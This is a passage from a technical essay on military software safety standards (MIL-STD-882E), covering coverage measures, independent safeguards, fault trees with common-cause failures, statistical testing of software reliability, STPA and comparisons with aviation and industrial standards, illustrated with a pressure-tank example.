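Design analysis includes the order in which a program's operations run. One of Whitford's examples is a weapon program with two threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor. The low-priority thread checks that the weapon has not shut down and prepares to start the fuzing sequence. Before it can do so, the high-priority thread detects a critical fault and sets the weapon's state to shutdown. When the low-priority thread resumes, it has already made its check, so it overwrites the shutdown and starts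 the fuzing sequence.

The fix is to put the check and the change of state under one lock, so that the other thread cannot change the state in between. Ordinary tests would probably miss the mistake, because the fault has to arrive in the short gap between the two steps, but someone who studies the design can find it without relying on that timing. This is a good argument for design analysis and a reason to worry about index 3, where the standard does not require any.

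Code analysis works backwards from the dangerous decision to every input that can affect it. The Department of Defense's handbook covers several kinds, including data flow analysis, which follows a value such as the pressure reading through the program, and interrupt analysis, which examines what happens when an urgent signal interrupts a calculation. It also covers formal proofs that the code is correct. For index 1 functions, the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities tell analysts to set specific objectives before they start. The analysts then check, for example, whether the code handles abnormal inputs, whether it contains unintended functions, and whether two threads could each wait for the other forever. They report every error to the programmers as a formal defect.

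The testing is also meant to do more than show that the software meets its specification. Whitford describes in-depth tests that push the software to the limits of its data and timing, overload it, send it messages in the wrong order and deliberately introduce faults, and would run them at index 3 too. The authorities require tests of failure modes at every index, but their longer list of abnormal conditions, which includes invalid values and zero, applies only to indexes 1 and 2. An index 3 function could therefore meet every item in the guide and still fall short of Whitford's description of in-depth testing.

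### MC/DC and the other measures of coverage

Testers also need to know how much of the code their tests have exercised. The authorities use three measures of this, each stricter than the last.

Suppose the vent should open if either of two pressure sensors reads high, but the programmer writes "and" instead of "or", so it opens only if both do. The controller works correctly until one sensor breaks, and then the vent never opens.

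| Measure | Indexes that need it | Smallest set of tests on the faulty code | Finds the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage: every statement runs | 1 to 3 | Both sensors high | No |
| Condition/decision coverage: every condition, and the decision as a whole, comes out both true and false | 1 and 2 | Both high; both low | No |
| MC/DC: each condition is shown to change the outcome by itself | 1 | Both high; only the first high; only the second high | Yes |

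In the first two rows, the faulty controller passes every test. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires testers to try one high sensor at a time. In that case, the vent should open according to the specification, but the controller keeps it shut, so the test fails.

MC/DC needs at least one more test than the number of conditions in a decision. For ten independent conditions, that can be as few as 11 tests, whereas testing every combination of true and false would take 1,024.

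MC/DC can't reveal a missing condition, because it applies only to code that somebody has written. If the programmer forgot that sensors can break, the program contains no condition for broken sensors, and the tests can reach full MC/DC without simulating one. Requirements analysis and tests with abnormal values are more likely to expose the omission. MC/DC also depends on a program's decisions appearing as conditions in its code, which is not true of most of what a neural network does.

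### When a programme skips the work

A programme may leave some of these tasks undone, but it must then treat the gap as a risk. If the tasks are "unspecified or incomplete", the Department of Defense requires the software's contribution to the system's risk to be documented as High for index 1, Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 and Low for index 4. The programme manager must then either fund the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment for acceptance of the risk, and must document the choice.

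The word "unspecified" matters because the government office may have left the code analysis out of the contract. The developer can then meet every contract requirement, but the office still has a High risk to deal with.

A programme manager can accept only Medium and Low risks, so skipping the required work is harder at the top of the scale than at the bottom. At indexes 3 and 4, the manager who saves money by skipping the work can also accept the resulting risk.

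The rating takes no account of the hardware beyond its effect on the index. In design D, two relief devices protect the tank and lower the index from 1 to 2, but a missing design analysis still counts as a Serious contribution.

The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities handle known shortcomings more flexibly. When analysts find that programmers have left out a safety requirement or only partly met it, they judge the risk case by case, according to the severity, the other protections and the system's ability to detect the failure and recover. The requirement remains in force and gets priority in the next version. A known fault can therefore receive a lower risk rating than a skipped search for faults. That is reasonable, since analysts can estimate the effect of the known fault but cannot say what the search would have found.

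Whitford reported in a 2015 briefing that programmes often stop analysing once they have assigned the index, and then only label the safety requirements and test them. At best, that provides enough evidence for index 3. A programme that did this would have to record a High or Serious risk for each function with index 1 or 2, without knowing what faults the software has. The briefing doesn't count such programmes and goes on to recommend a method for fixing the problem, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

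### Changing the rules for one programme

The government office and the developer can agree on the list of tasks between themselves, but changes to the matrix or the definitions need formal approval.

The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities advise programmes to change which indexes require a task rather than the wording of the task. In their example, a system has an extraordinary number of minor safety requirements and a tight schedule, so the programme limits one review to the safety-critical requirements and must document the reason. The authorities also recommend getting the agreement of the safety review boards that will eventually judge the result. They acknowledge that budgets and schedules influence these decisions, but warn that cuts made for those reasons are likely to increase the risk.

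The Department of the Air Force's rules for the Arnold test centre keep every entry in the matrix but reduce the four risk levels to three. They require the same tasks for everything rated High, which at Arnold includes the software risks that the standard rates Serious. An index 2 function there therefore needs an analysis of its code as well as its design, and the software in design D would get the same scrutiny as the software in design A.

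For other hazards, the centre treats software more strictly than hardware. If a hardware fault creates a risk that the standard would call Serious, the centre rates it Medium, and the commander or director of the responsible group or division can accept it. The centre rates a software risk with the same label High and sends it to the commander of the whole centre. The Air Force does not explain the difference in these rules. It may reflect less confidence in judgements about software, or the convenience of having one set of tasks for the two most demanding indexes.

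The rules also contradict themselves about software with no safety impact. One paragraph requires only a statement that the software has no such impact, while a table still requires a Low risk assessment. For the program in design F, which records service dates for the accounts office, the difference is a little paperwork. The assessment could matter more if it led someone to check who else reads the dates.

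## When does an interlock, an automatic check or a person count as an independent safeguard?

Safeguards move a software function out of control category 1, and category 3 requires redundant ones. When the worst outcome is Catastrophic, how much analysis the software needs therefore depends mostly on its safeguards. The Department of Defense requires "independent" safeguards in categories 2 and 3 but does not define the word.

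### What earns the credit

The category definitions imply four conditions for a safeguard to count as independent. Engineers must have planned how the safeguard will detect a problem and how it will respond. It must have time to act before the mishap. Whatever made the software fail must not also disable the safeguard.

The pressure switch in design B meets all four. It detects high pressure with its own sensor, cuts the pump's power at a set limit, and has twenty minutes to do so. Suppose a cheaper version of the switch uses the controller's sensor instead. If that sensor breaks and reads zero, the controller keeps the vent shut and the switch leaves the pump running, so one fault defeats both devices even though the drawing still shows two.

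A sensor is only one of the things that two devices can share.

| What the controller and the switch share | How one fault defeats both | A remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A power supply | A blown fuse stops both | A switch that stops the pump when it loses power |
| A computer | A frozen processor stops both programs | Separate hardware |
| A pressure limit | An engineer calculates the limit wrongly and enters it in both | A second calculation from the tank's test records |
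| A technician | The technician makes the same calibration mistake twice | Different people, or an independent check |

In a common-cause failure, one event disables several parts, and in a common-mode failure, several parts fail in the same way. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which covers vehicles and weapons with no crew aboard, calls for designers to minimise both, along with single points of failure, wherever they would lead to a High or Serious risk.

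The guide also says that a weapon should have at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent a launch by itself, and that a safety-significant command should need two different messages in the right order. It says the software should store safety-significant data in more than one area of memory and compare the copies before using them. Comparing the copies catches a memory fault, but it would not catch a wrong pressure limit that someone had entered in both places.

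Checks inside a program are harder to count as independent safeguards than separate devices are. In its 2010 handbook, the Department of Defense says that a software interlock generally needs two or more signals from independent sources. The handbook gives the example of a hospital computer that sets a flag every six hours to tell a machine to give a patient medication. A timer error could set the flag every hour and cause an overdose. If the machine also needed several other signals, a wrongly set flag alone would not release a dose.

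Several signals can all depend on one part. The handbook warns that some compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, use a single processor flag for every comparison. If that flag fails, every check in the program can pass at once, and nobody would see the problem by reading the source code.

One solution is to run the check on separate hardware. In an example from the 2021 guide, a driverless ground vehicle runs its stability checks on a different processor from its navigation software. The guide also recommends "deterministic checkpoints", where a person or a simple program reviews the complex software's planned actions and can stop them. The program should behave predictably so that engineers can test it thoroughly, even if they cannot test the software it supervises as thoroughly.

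The guide also defines "control entity", a term MIL-STD-882E leaves undefined, as a human or software with authority to command the vehicle. This supports the reading that a computer can be a control entity, but the definition applies only within the guide. It also doesn't settle whether a control entity is independent, because a program can have authority to stop the vent controller and still rely on the controller's sensor.

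A safeguard must also work when it is needed. A relief valve that has corroded shut gives no protection, even though it still appears on the drawing. MIL-STD-882E requires programmes to validate that the safeguards they select are effective, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection.

### The order of mitigations

The Department of Defense ranks the ways to reduce a risk in order of decreasing effectiveness. On the tank, they might look like this:

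1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material, such as a pump that cannot reach the pressure at which the tank bursts.
2. Change the design to make the mishap less severe or less likely, for example with a smaller tank or a thicker wall.
3. Add engineered features or devices, such as the pressure switch or a relief valve.
4. Add warning devices, such as the alarm in design C.
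5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. An example is a rule that someone must read the gauge every hour.

Designers should move down the list only when the better options are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough. They can combine several options. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, the department says they should avoid relying on the fifth group alone. The word "should" makes this advice, but a programme that ignored it would be expected to justify that choice. The 2021 guide likewise states a strong preference for safety functions built into the design over procedures.

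The ranking makes sense if one asks what has to go right at the moment of danger. The weaker pump needs nothing to go right. A relief valve has to open. An alarm has to sound, and someone has to hear it, understand it and reach the vent in time. A procedure depends on a person remembering it on an ordinary day when nothing seems wrong.

Control categories do not follow the same ranking. Design B has an engineered device and design C has a warning, yet both are in category 2. The weaker pump would do more than either, because it would make a burst impossible and leave no Catastrophic outcome to grade. A thicker wall might make a burst much less likely without changing the category, because the software would have the same control over the vent.

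### Table B-I counts people like devices

An appendix to MIL-STD-882E uses a different measure. Its Table B-I gives example criteria for rating defects found in software. For the most severe mishaps, the rating depends on how many safeguards would remain if the defect took effect.

| Risk level | Safeguards left against a Catastrophic or Critical mishap | Equivalent defect for a Marginal or Negligible mishap |
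|---|---|---|
| High | No independent interlock, or the defect leads directly to the mishap | None listed |
| Serious | One interlock or human action | Leads directly to the mishap |
| Medium | Two interlocks or human actions | Leaves a single point of failure |
| Low | Three interlocks or human actions | Two interlocks or human actions remain |

Suppose analysts find a defect that keeps the tank's vent shut. In design A nothing else can prevent the burst, so the defect's risk is High. In design B the pressure switch can still prevent it, so the risk is Serious. In design D two relief devices can still prevent it, so the risk is Medium.

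The appendix is only guidance, but practitioners take the table seriously. Smith's 2012 briefing on the software part of MIL-STD-882E says programmes should use the table to assess software's contribution to risk.

The phrase "interlocks or human actions" is a problem because it lets people take the place of devices. If the site removed the relief devices from design D and told two technicians to watch the pressure gauge, the defect could still be rated Medium. With a third technician, it could be rated Low. But the only protection would be a procedure, which the department ranks last and advises against using alone for a hazard like this. The three technicians might also have the same training, read the same gauge and assume that one of the others was watching.

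The High row suggests the opposite, because it mentions interlocks but not human actions. If the wording is taken literally, a defect that leaves three technicians and no interlock is both High and Low. The department may have worded the row carelessly, but High is the sensible rating because it agrees with the caution about procedures. A programme could avoid the dispute by stating in its plans that at least one of the safeguards it counts must be a device.

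Table B-I rates a defect that leads directly to a Negligible mishap as Serious, although the ordinary risk matrix never rates a Negligible mishap above Medium.

Counting safeguards also doesn't account for how reliable each one is, so a relief valve that sticks one time in ten counts the same as one that sticks one time in 10,000.

### A fault tree for two relief devices

A fault tree accounts for the quality of each safeguard by assigning it a probability of failure. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities list an initial fault tree for the most important hazards as a best practice.

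If the software in design D fails to send the command to open the vent, the operator has nothing to confirm, so only the spring-loaded valve and the bursting disc can prevent a burst. The burst is at the top of the fault tree, and an "and" gate below it joins the failures of the software, the valve and the disc, which must all happen to cause it.

As in the earlier comparison of designs A and B, the software's probability of failure is 1, which the Department of Defense calls for in its handbook when analysts have no evidence for a lower figure. If each relief device fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, the chance of a burst in one dangerous surge is:

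1 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Multiplying the two failure probabilities is correct only if the disc is no more likely to fail when the valve has failed. But the devices may share an inlet pipe that could become blocked. Someone may have closed an isolation valve below both of them for maintenance and forgotten to reopen it. Or one engineer may have set the opening pressure too high for both.

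Assume, for illustration, that 5% of each device's failures come from causes that disable the other device as well. Engineers call this share the beta factor. The calculation then has two parts:

- Shared failures: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
- Separate failures that happen to coincide: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009

The total is about 0.000051, or 5 in 100,000. The tank is about 50 times more likely to burst than in the first calculation, although each device is as reliable as before.

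| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance of a burst per surge |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 10,000 |

With devices this reliable, shared causes disable both more often than coincidence does once they account for more than about one failure in 1,000. A third relief device on the same pipe would hardly help. If the 5% of shared failures disabled all three, the chance of a burst would still be about 5 in 100,000, compared with one in a billion for three fully independent devices. The money would be better spent on a second pipe.

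The risk here is Serious with or without the mistake about independence. If the tank meets one such surge in its life, 5 in 100,000 and one in a million are both Remote on the department's example scale, where Improbable means less than one in a million.

The risk level does change for the better valves in the earlier risk matrix example, which jammed in one surge out of 5,000. Two independent valves made the risk Medium. If 5% of the failures are shared, the chance of a burst is about one in 100,000 and the risk is Serious. A programme manager could accept the Medium risk but not the Serious one, so who can accept the risk may depend on how often the valves are assumed to fail together.

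Setting the software's failure probability to 1 accounts for software that does nothing useful, but not for software that can disable the safeguards. If the controller could also close the isolation valve below the relief devices, one mistake in its code could cause the surge and remove the protection. The "and" gate would then be wrong, and changing the probabilities under it would not fix the tree.

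The handbook allows analysts to use a figure below 1 if they can support it with sound statistics and evidence from the required analysis and testing, though it also says that assigning probabilities to software faults "is not a mature discipline". For the tank, the cautious figure of 1 is useful because it shows what the relief devices must achieve without help from the code.

### Can a fault tree check the category?

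Fault trees show how much protection remains after the software has failed, which is close to what a control category is meant to describe. Smith (2018) therefore tried to infer the category from the probability of the tree's top event, in the conference presentation *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*.

Smith set the software's probability of failure to 1, hardware failures to one in 10,000 and operator errors to one in 1,000. Small example trees for each category then produced a rule of thumb:

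| Probability of the mishap if the software always fails | Likely category |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 | 1 or 2, after further study |
| From 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| From 1 in a trillion to 1 in 100 million | 3 |
| No mishap can follow | 4 or 5 |

The test case was a fault tree for an inadvertent launch from a fictitious launcher. It combined failures of software, firmware, operators and mechanical parts. With the software and firmware assumed certain to fail, the probability of an inadvertent launch was 1.01 in a million, so Smith placed the function in category 2. Smith called this assessment conservative and suggested confirming it with the functional hazard analysis and a list of the combinations of failures that could cause the launch.

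The rule works best for category 1. If the tree gives a probability of 1, the function is in category 1, whatever safeguards the programme claims. Below that, the probability cannot distinguish the categories. Smith's example trees for software that commands hardware give one in 100 million for both category 2 and category 3, because both contain two hardware safeguards. The difference is that in category 3 a control entity must complete the command, and Smith left open how to show that in the tree.

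The rule also makes the category depend on how reliable the parts are. The relief devices in design D give one in a million, which falls in the range for category 2, although the design meets the definition of category 3. Devices ten times as reliable would bring the result to the edge of category 3 without any change in what the software controls.

Smith's tree for category 2 assumes at least two safety mechanisms, since the definition uses the plural. Design B has only one pressure switch, so a reviewer who agreed with Smith could put it in category 1. That would change the index only if the worst outcome were Critical, in which case it would be 1 instead of 2.

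The largest problem with Smith's fault trees is the assumption that software failures are independent. When Smith reduced the software's probability of failure from 1 to 0.1 and left the firmware's at 1, the chance of a launch fell from 1.01 in a million to 3.77 in a trillion, a factor of about 270,000. A single software failure in the tree would have reduced it by a factor of ten, so the larger drop implies that the tree multiplies at least six software failures together as if they were independent. If one mistake in the requirements could cause all of them, the chance would be nearer one in ten million. Smith also excluded software interlocks from the trees and acknowledged that including them could change the conclusions.

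### Separately written programs make the same mistakes

Programs might fail independently if different people wrote them. The Department of Defense lists "N-version design", in which several teams write the same program separately, among the measures a programme can consider. Whitford gives the similar example of the Boeing 777, whose computing lanes are programmed in different languages.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on one million randomly generated inputs.

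Most of the versions failed on fewer than one input in 1,000. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. Students who had not copied one another made mistakes on the same inputs because some inputs were harder to handle.

The experiment used students and a single problem, so the factor of ten does not apply to other software, but the reason for the result probably does. If the specification for the tank controller never mentions broken sensors, two teams may both write code that treats a reading of zero as an empty tank. A second program can still help, since most inputs that made one version fail in the experiment did not make the others fail, but it would be a mistake to multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both programs fail together.

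*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found a similar pattern. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree about a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

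This 60% cannot replace the 5% in the relief valve calculation. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while a fault tree requires the probability that the second model fails when the first has failed. An engineer who wants credit for one model checking another would have to measure that probability on the actual task, using the cases the first model gets wrong.

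### How reliable is a person who has to step in?

People do not share a program's coding mistakes, and they can notice things that nobody planned for. Their weaknesses are attention and time.

The work of wartime radar operators prompted Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, and had to press a key when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

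Suppose the tank's only safeguard is an operator who watches the gauge and misses a quarter of the dangerous surges. With the software's failure probability set to 1, the tank would burst in one surge out of four. Smith's figure for operator error would make it one in 1,000. Neither figure is right for every job. Mackworth's signals were faint, and no alarm drew attention to them, so the result applies better to watching a gauge than to answering the loud alarm in design C. The gap between the two figures shows how much a fault tree's result can depend on the error rate the analyst assumes for a person.

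Even a person who notices a problem needs enough time to act on it. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), tested 26 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles an hour. The car occasionally asked the driver to take back control in non-urgent conditions. The median time to do so was about four and a half seconds, rising to about six seconds when the drivers had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 seconds to about 26.

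An analyst who used the median would credit a person with a ten-second intervention that some people could not complete. After taking hold of the wheel, the driver also still has to work out what is wrong. In design C the operator has ten minutes for a two-minute job, which leaves room for a slow response. If the pump were faster and the tank burst three minutes after the alarm, the average operator might still succeed, but the analyst would need to know how long the slowest one takes. The same limits apply to people who approve an AI agent's actions or rely on its advice.

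Engineers can test an operator's response with drills, sounding the alarm without notice at different hours, including the end of a night shift, and recording the slowest response and every miss. Twenty successful drills would give useful evidence about response time, but little evidence that the operator fails no more than once in 1,000 alarms. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 drills without a failure. A valve manufacturer can open and close a valve 3,000 times on a test bench, but hardly any site could run that many drills, so a failure rate of one in 1,000 for an operator is usually a judgement.

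## How well does the scheme stand up to criticism and to other standards?

A software failure rate is hard to establish for the same mathematical reason as an operator's, although engineers can test software around the clock. They have argued for decades about whether they can measure such rates, and the Department of Defense left these rates out of its software method.

### Can testing establish a failure rate?

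Suppose the vent controller fails in a fraction p of dangerous surges, and a test team runs it through n simulated surges that are typical of real ones. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team can reject any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that the controller fails in at most about 3/n of surges. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

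In the next table, each trial lasts twenty minutes, the time the slow pump in design B takes to bring the tank to bursting pressure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure | Time on one test bench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 14 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 114 years |

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a table built on the same rule (reproduced in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*).

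Software that works continuously is harder to test than software that acts only in an emergency. NASA engineers Butler and Finelli set out the problem in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure, and even with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

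Targets like this are defensible. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the requirement that airliner systems have at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

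Fitting a curve to the failures found during debugging and extrapolating from it doesn't help much. Butler and Finelli did this with published data on six programs. For one of them, the curve implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and the ones that remain rarely cause failures. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

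The other shortcut is to run several separately written versions and multiply their failure rates. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a team could test for 100 years, probably never see a joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

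Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing takes much less time when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run each one quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, their million years shrinks to about sixteen months. They set such systems aside because most real-time software doesn't work this way. The tank's vent function does, because it matters only during a surge and testers can simulate surges one after another.

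A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system is similar, and nuclear engineers have adopted statistical testing. In *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) developed a way for the US nuclear regulator to estimate the chance that such software fails when called upon. *A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Software Reliability* describes how researchers applied the approach to a control system at a test reactor in Idaho.

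The trials must match the software's operational profile, the mix of conditions it will meet in service, each in its real proportion. If a pressure sensor is broken in one surge out of 500, about six of 3,000 trials should have a broken sensor. The method is weak because a team that never thought of broken sensors will leave them out of the tests for the same reason the programmer left them out of the code, and 3,000 successes will then be no evidence that the software can handle them.

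Daniels and Tudor object more broadly that the usual model gives each run the same chance of success, like tosses of one coin, while most programs carry information over from earlier runs. In their example, a program that mishandles 29 February starts on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without failure, and fails on 29 February 2020. They accept that the model might suit a simple interlock that keeps no memory of past runs.

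Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that Daniels and Tudor's examples violate the model's conditions for use. The leap-year example supports this reply, because four years of continuous running passes through the calendar only once, whereas 3,000 trials with randomly drawn dates would have about an 87% chance of including a 29 February. But the practical difficulty remains, since someone has to know that the date matters before drawing it at random. Daniels and Tudor also point out that the count of trials generally has to restart from zero when a program is changed.

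The department's pessimism is therefore justified for software that runs continuously and for rates near one in a million. For a rarely used function like the vent, with a target near one in 1,000, six weeks of bench testing could provide a usable failure probability. In the fault tree for design B, replacing the assumed software failure probability of 1 with a supported 0.001 would cut the chance of a burst from one in 1,000 surges to one in a million, if the pressure switch were independent. The military handbook allows this substitution, though the index would stay at 1.

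### Does more rigor produce safer software?

The military matrix does not use failure rates, but its users still need some reason to think that its extra tasks work. The matrix is based on the assumption that if it requires 53 tasks for one function and 26 for another, the first will contain fewer dangerous mistakes. That is plausible, but few people have measured it.

The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) found little systematic evidence about which development methods produce dependable software. It recommended that developers state explicitly what the software must do to be safe and give direct evidence for each claim, since following a respected process is not enough. Some of the military tasks produce direct evidence, such as a trace from each safety requirement to its tests. Others, such as following a coding standard, are good practice but have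 a less certain effect on accidents.

In one of the few comparisons between levels, engineers in Britain used static analysis, which examines code without running it, on military transport aircraft software that had already passed through DO-178B, the civil aviation software standard of the time. Andy German reported in 2003 that they found no significant difference in faults between level A, the most demanding, and level B. The main extra demand at level A is MC/DC, which also separates index 1 from index 2 in the joint services' guide. This doesn't prove that the extra testing was wasted, because the comparison counted faults rather than accidents and level A functions may have been harder to write.

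The best evidence for rigor is the safety record of airliners. Daniels and Tudor report that, in nearly 30 years, investigators have not blamed the loss of any airliner in passenger service on DO-178B or DO-178C software that failed to meet its requirements. More than 27,000 commercial jets were flying when they wrote. But every airliner's critical software goes through much the same process, so there is no comparable fleet whose software was developed with less rigor. Pilots, backup systems and cautious design also contributed to the record.

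A method's past success justifies only modest confidence in the next product. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has met its target on all of n products, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will meet the target on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten products, that chance is 11/12, so the eleventh product has about an 8% chance of falling short. They call even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is like the old ones.

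Daniels and Tudor hope that formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software, will do better. They describe a 2018 trial at Warwick University in which engineers planted 48 errors in the requirements and designs of car software. Human reviewers, a commercial tool and a formal-methods tool each found all 48. The formal tool also found an error that nobody had planted, and was 60% to 80% faster. Tudor's company makes the tool. Because every method found all the planted errors, the trial is better evidence about speed than about safety.

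The scheme may also put its added rigor in the wrong place. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Computing System Safety* (2021), a guide for companies that launch rockets, identifies deficient requirements as the largest single factor in software project failures. Daniels and Tudor find the same weakness in airliner accidents. But the five tasks that the military guide adds at index 1 all concern the code, and they cannot make up for a gap in the specification.

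This is a reason to be uneasy about index 4, where MIL-STD-882E requires no analysis of the requirements. It doesn't justify dropping the code analysis, because code may cause few accidents only as a result of the work developers put into it.

### Accidents in which every part works

An Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw in 1993. Its software was designed to hold back the thrust reversers and ground spoilers, which help stop the aircraft, until sensors showed weight on both main landing gear legs. This requirement protects against deploying them in the air, but it delayed them when the crew needed them, even though the software worked as specified. Daniels and Tudor describe the same pattern in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, where a sensor failed and the flight control software, as specified, pushed the nose down.

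Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also ran the experiment on separately written programs, draws on cases like these in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that many accidents in complex systems come from unsafe interactions between parts, even when no part fails. She therefore treats safety as a matter of control. People and machines must keep the system within safe limits, and an accident shows that their control was inadequate. Analysts who start by asking how each part can fail may never consider a command that the software carries out correctly but at the wrong moment.

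Leveson's alternative is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which has four steps. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which conditions could lead to them. For the tank, these conditions are pressure above what the steel can hold and gas escaping where someone is standing. The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what commands each part and what information comes back. Next they look for circumstances in which each command would be unsafe. Finally, they work out how each unsafe command could come about, including through a wrong belief about the state of the system.

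The third step uses four prompts. For the command to open the vent, the results might be:

| Prompt | Unsafe case |
|---|---|
| The command is missing | Pressure surges and the vent stays shut |
| The command is given | Pressure surges and the vent opens on time, but a technician is beside the outlet |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The vent opens after the pressure has passed what the steel can hold |
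| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The vent closes at the first dip in pressure while the pump is still running |

In the second case the sensor, the controller and the valve all work. Even index 1 testing could confirm that the vent opens promptly without revealing the danger. The fix has to come from outside the program, perhaps by moving the outlet or fencing it off. A software interlock that kept the vent shut whenever someone was near would protect the technician from the jet, but like the Warsaw requirement, it could block a needed command and cause a worse accident.

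Military practice is not very different, however. MIL-STD-882E defines a hazard as a condition, which need not involve a failure. The joint services' four kinds of failure already cover missing, mistimed and out-of-order actions, and their guide has analysts list things the system should not do. A thoughtful team could find all four cases in the table with the ordinary worksheet. STPA makes the second case harder to miss because analysts using it routinely examine correct commands.

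Blake Abrecht and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft* (2016), applied STPA to the system that warns the crew of the UH-60MU, a version of the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter, about electrical and flight control problems. They compared their results with a separate analysis that had used MIL-STD-882E and a civil aviation method. They found the same causes of hazards, as well as design flaws, crew behaviour and interactions between components that the earlier analysis had missed. Leveson was a co-author, and a longer list of causes doesn't show how many accidents it would prevent, but the result supports using STPA and MIL-STD-882E together.

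STPA fits easily into the MIL-STD-882E process, which has eight steps: document the approach, identify hazards, assess the risk, identify mitigations, reduce the risk, verify the reduction, accept the remaining risk, and manage it for the life of the system. STPA can supply much of the material for identifying hazards and mitigations. It does not produce a risk level for anyone to accept or an index that determines how much testing programmers do, so a programme that used it would still need the matrix.

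Car makers have met the same criticism and responded with a second standard. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, is based on the assumption that a system will be safe if it implements its design perfectly. The second standard, ISO 21448, covers the gap between correct implementation and safety, including incomplete requirements and the limits of sensors. Koopman and Widen think this gap is wider for driverless cars. Some robotaxis that could not handle a situation safely stopped in place and blocked emergency crews. San Francisco's fire department eventually reported 74 incidents of interference by robotaxis.

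### The same valve under other standards

Most safety standards grade software, but they base the grade on different facts. The comparisons below are inferences from each standard's general rules, because no regulator has ruled on this imaginary tank. In every case a burst would kill people, and in the aircraft case it would also destroy the aircraft.

In civil aviation, engineers use SAE's ARP4754 to assign a development level from A to E, and DO-178C lists what each level requires of the software. The level depends first on severity. A function is level A if an error in it could cause a catastrophe and nothing else would prevent it. The architecture can then lower the level. If two independent parts must both go wrong to cause the catastrophe, engineers may develop one to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B.

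The vent software in design B could therefore be level C if the pressure switch is simple enough to count as the level A part. Level C requires tests that run every statement in the code but not MC/DC, which the military guide would require for the same software at index 1. Airliner rules, however, forbid any design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, so design A would fail because one broken sensor could burst the tank. The military matrix only gives design A's software an index of 1, leaving the missing backup to be handled under the rest of MIL-STD-882E.

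IEC 61508 starts from how much the function must reduce the risk. Engineers choose a tolerable accident rate, estimate how often the danger arises, and allow for other protection. The risk reduction still needed determines the safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Suppose surges come once a year and the tolerable rate is one burst in 20,000 years. In design A, the vent may then fail in only one surge out of 20,000, which is SIL 4. In design B, a pressure switch that fails once in 1,000 surges provides most of the protection, so the vent may fail in one surge out of 20, which is SIL 1. In design D, the two relief devices almost meet the target without help, so the software would not need a SIL.

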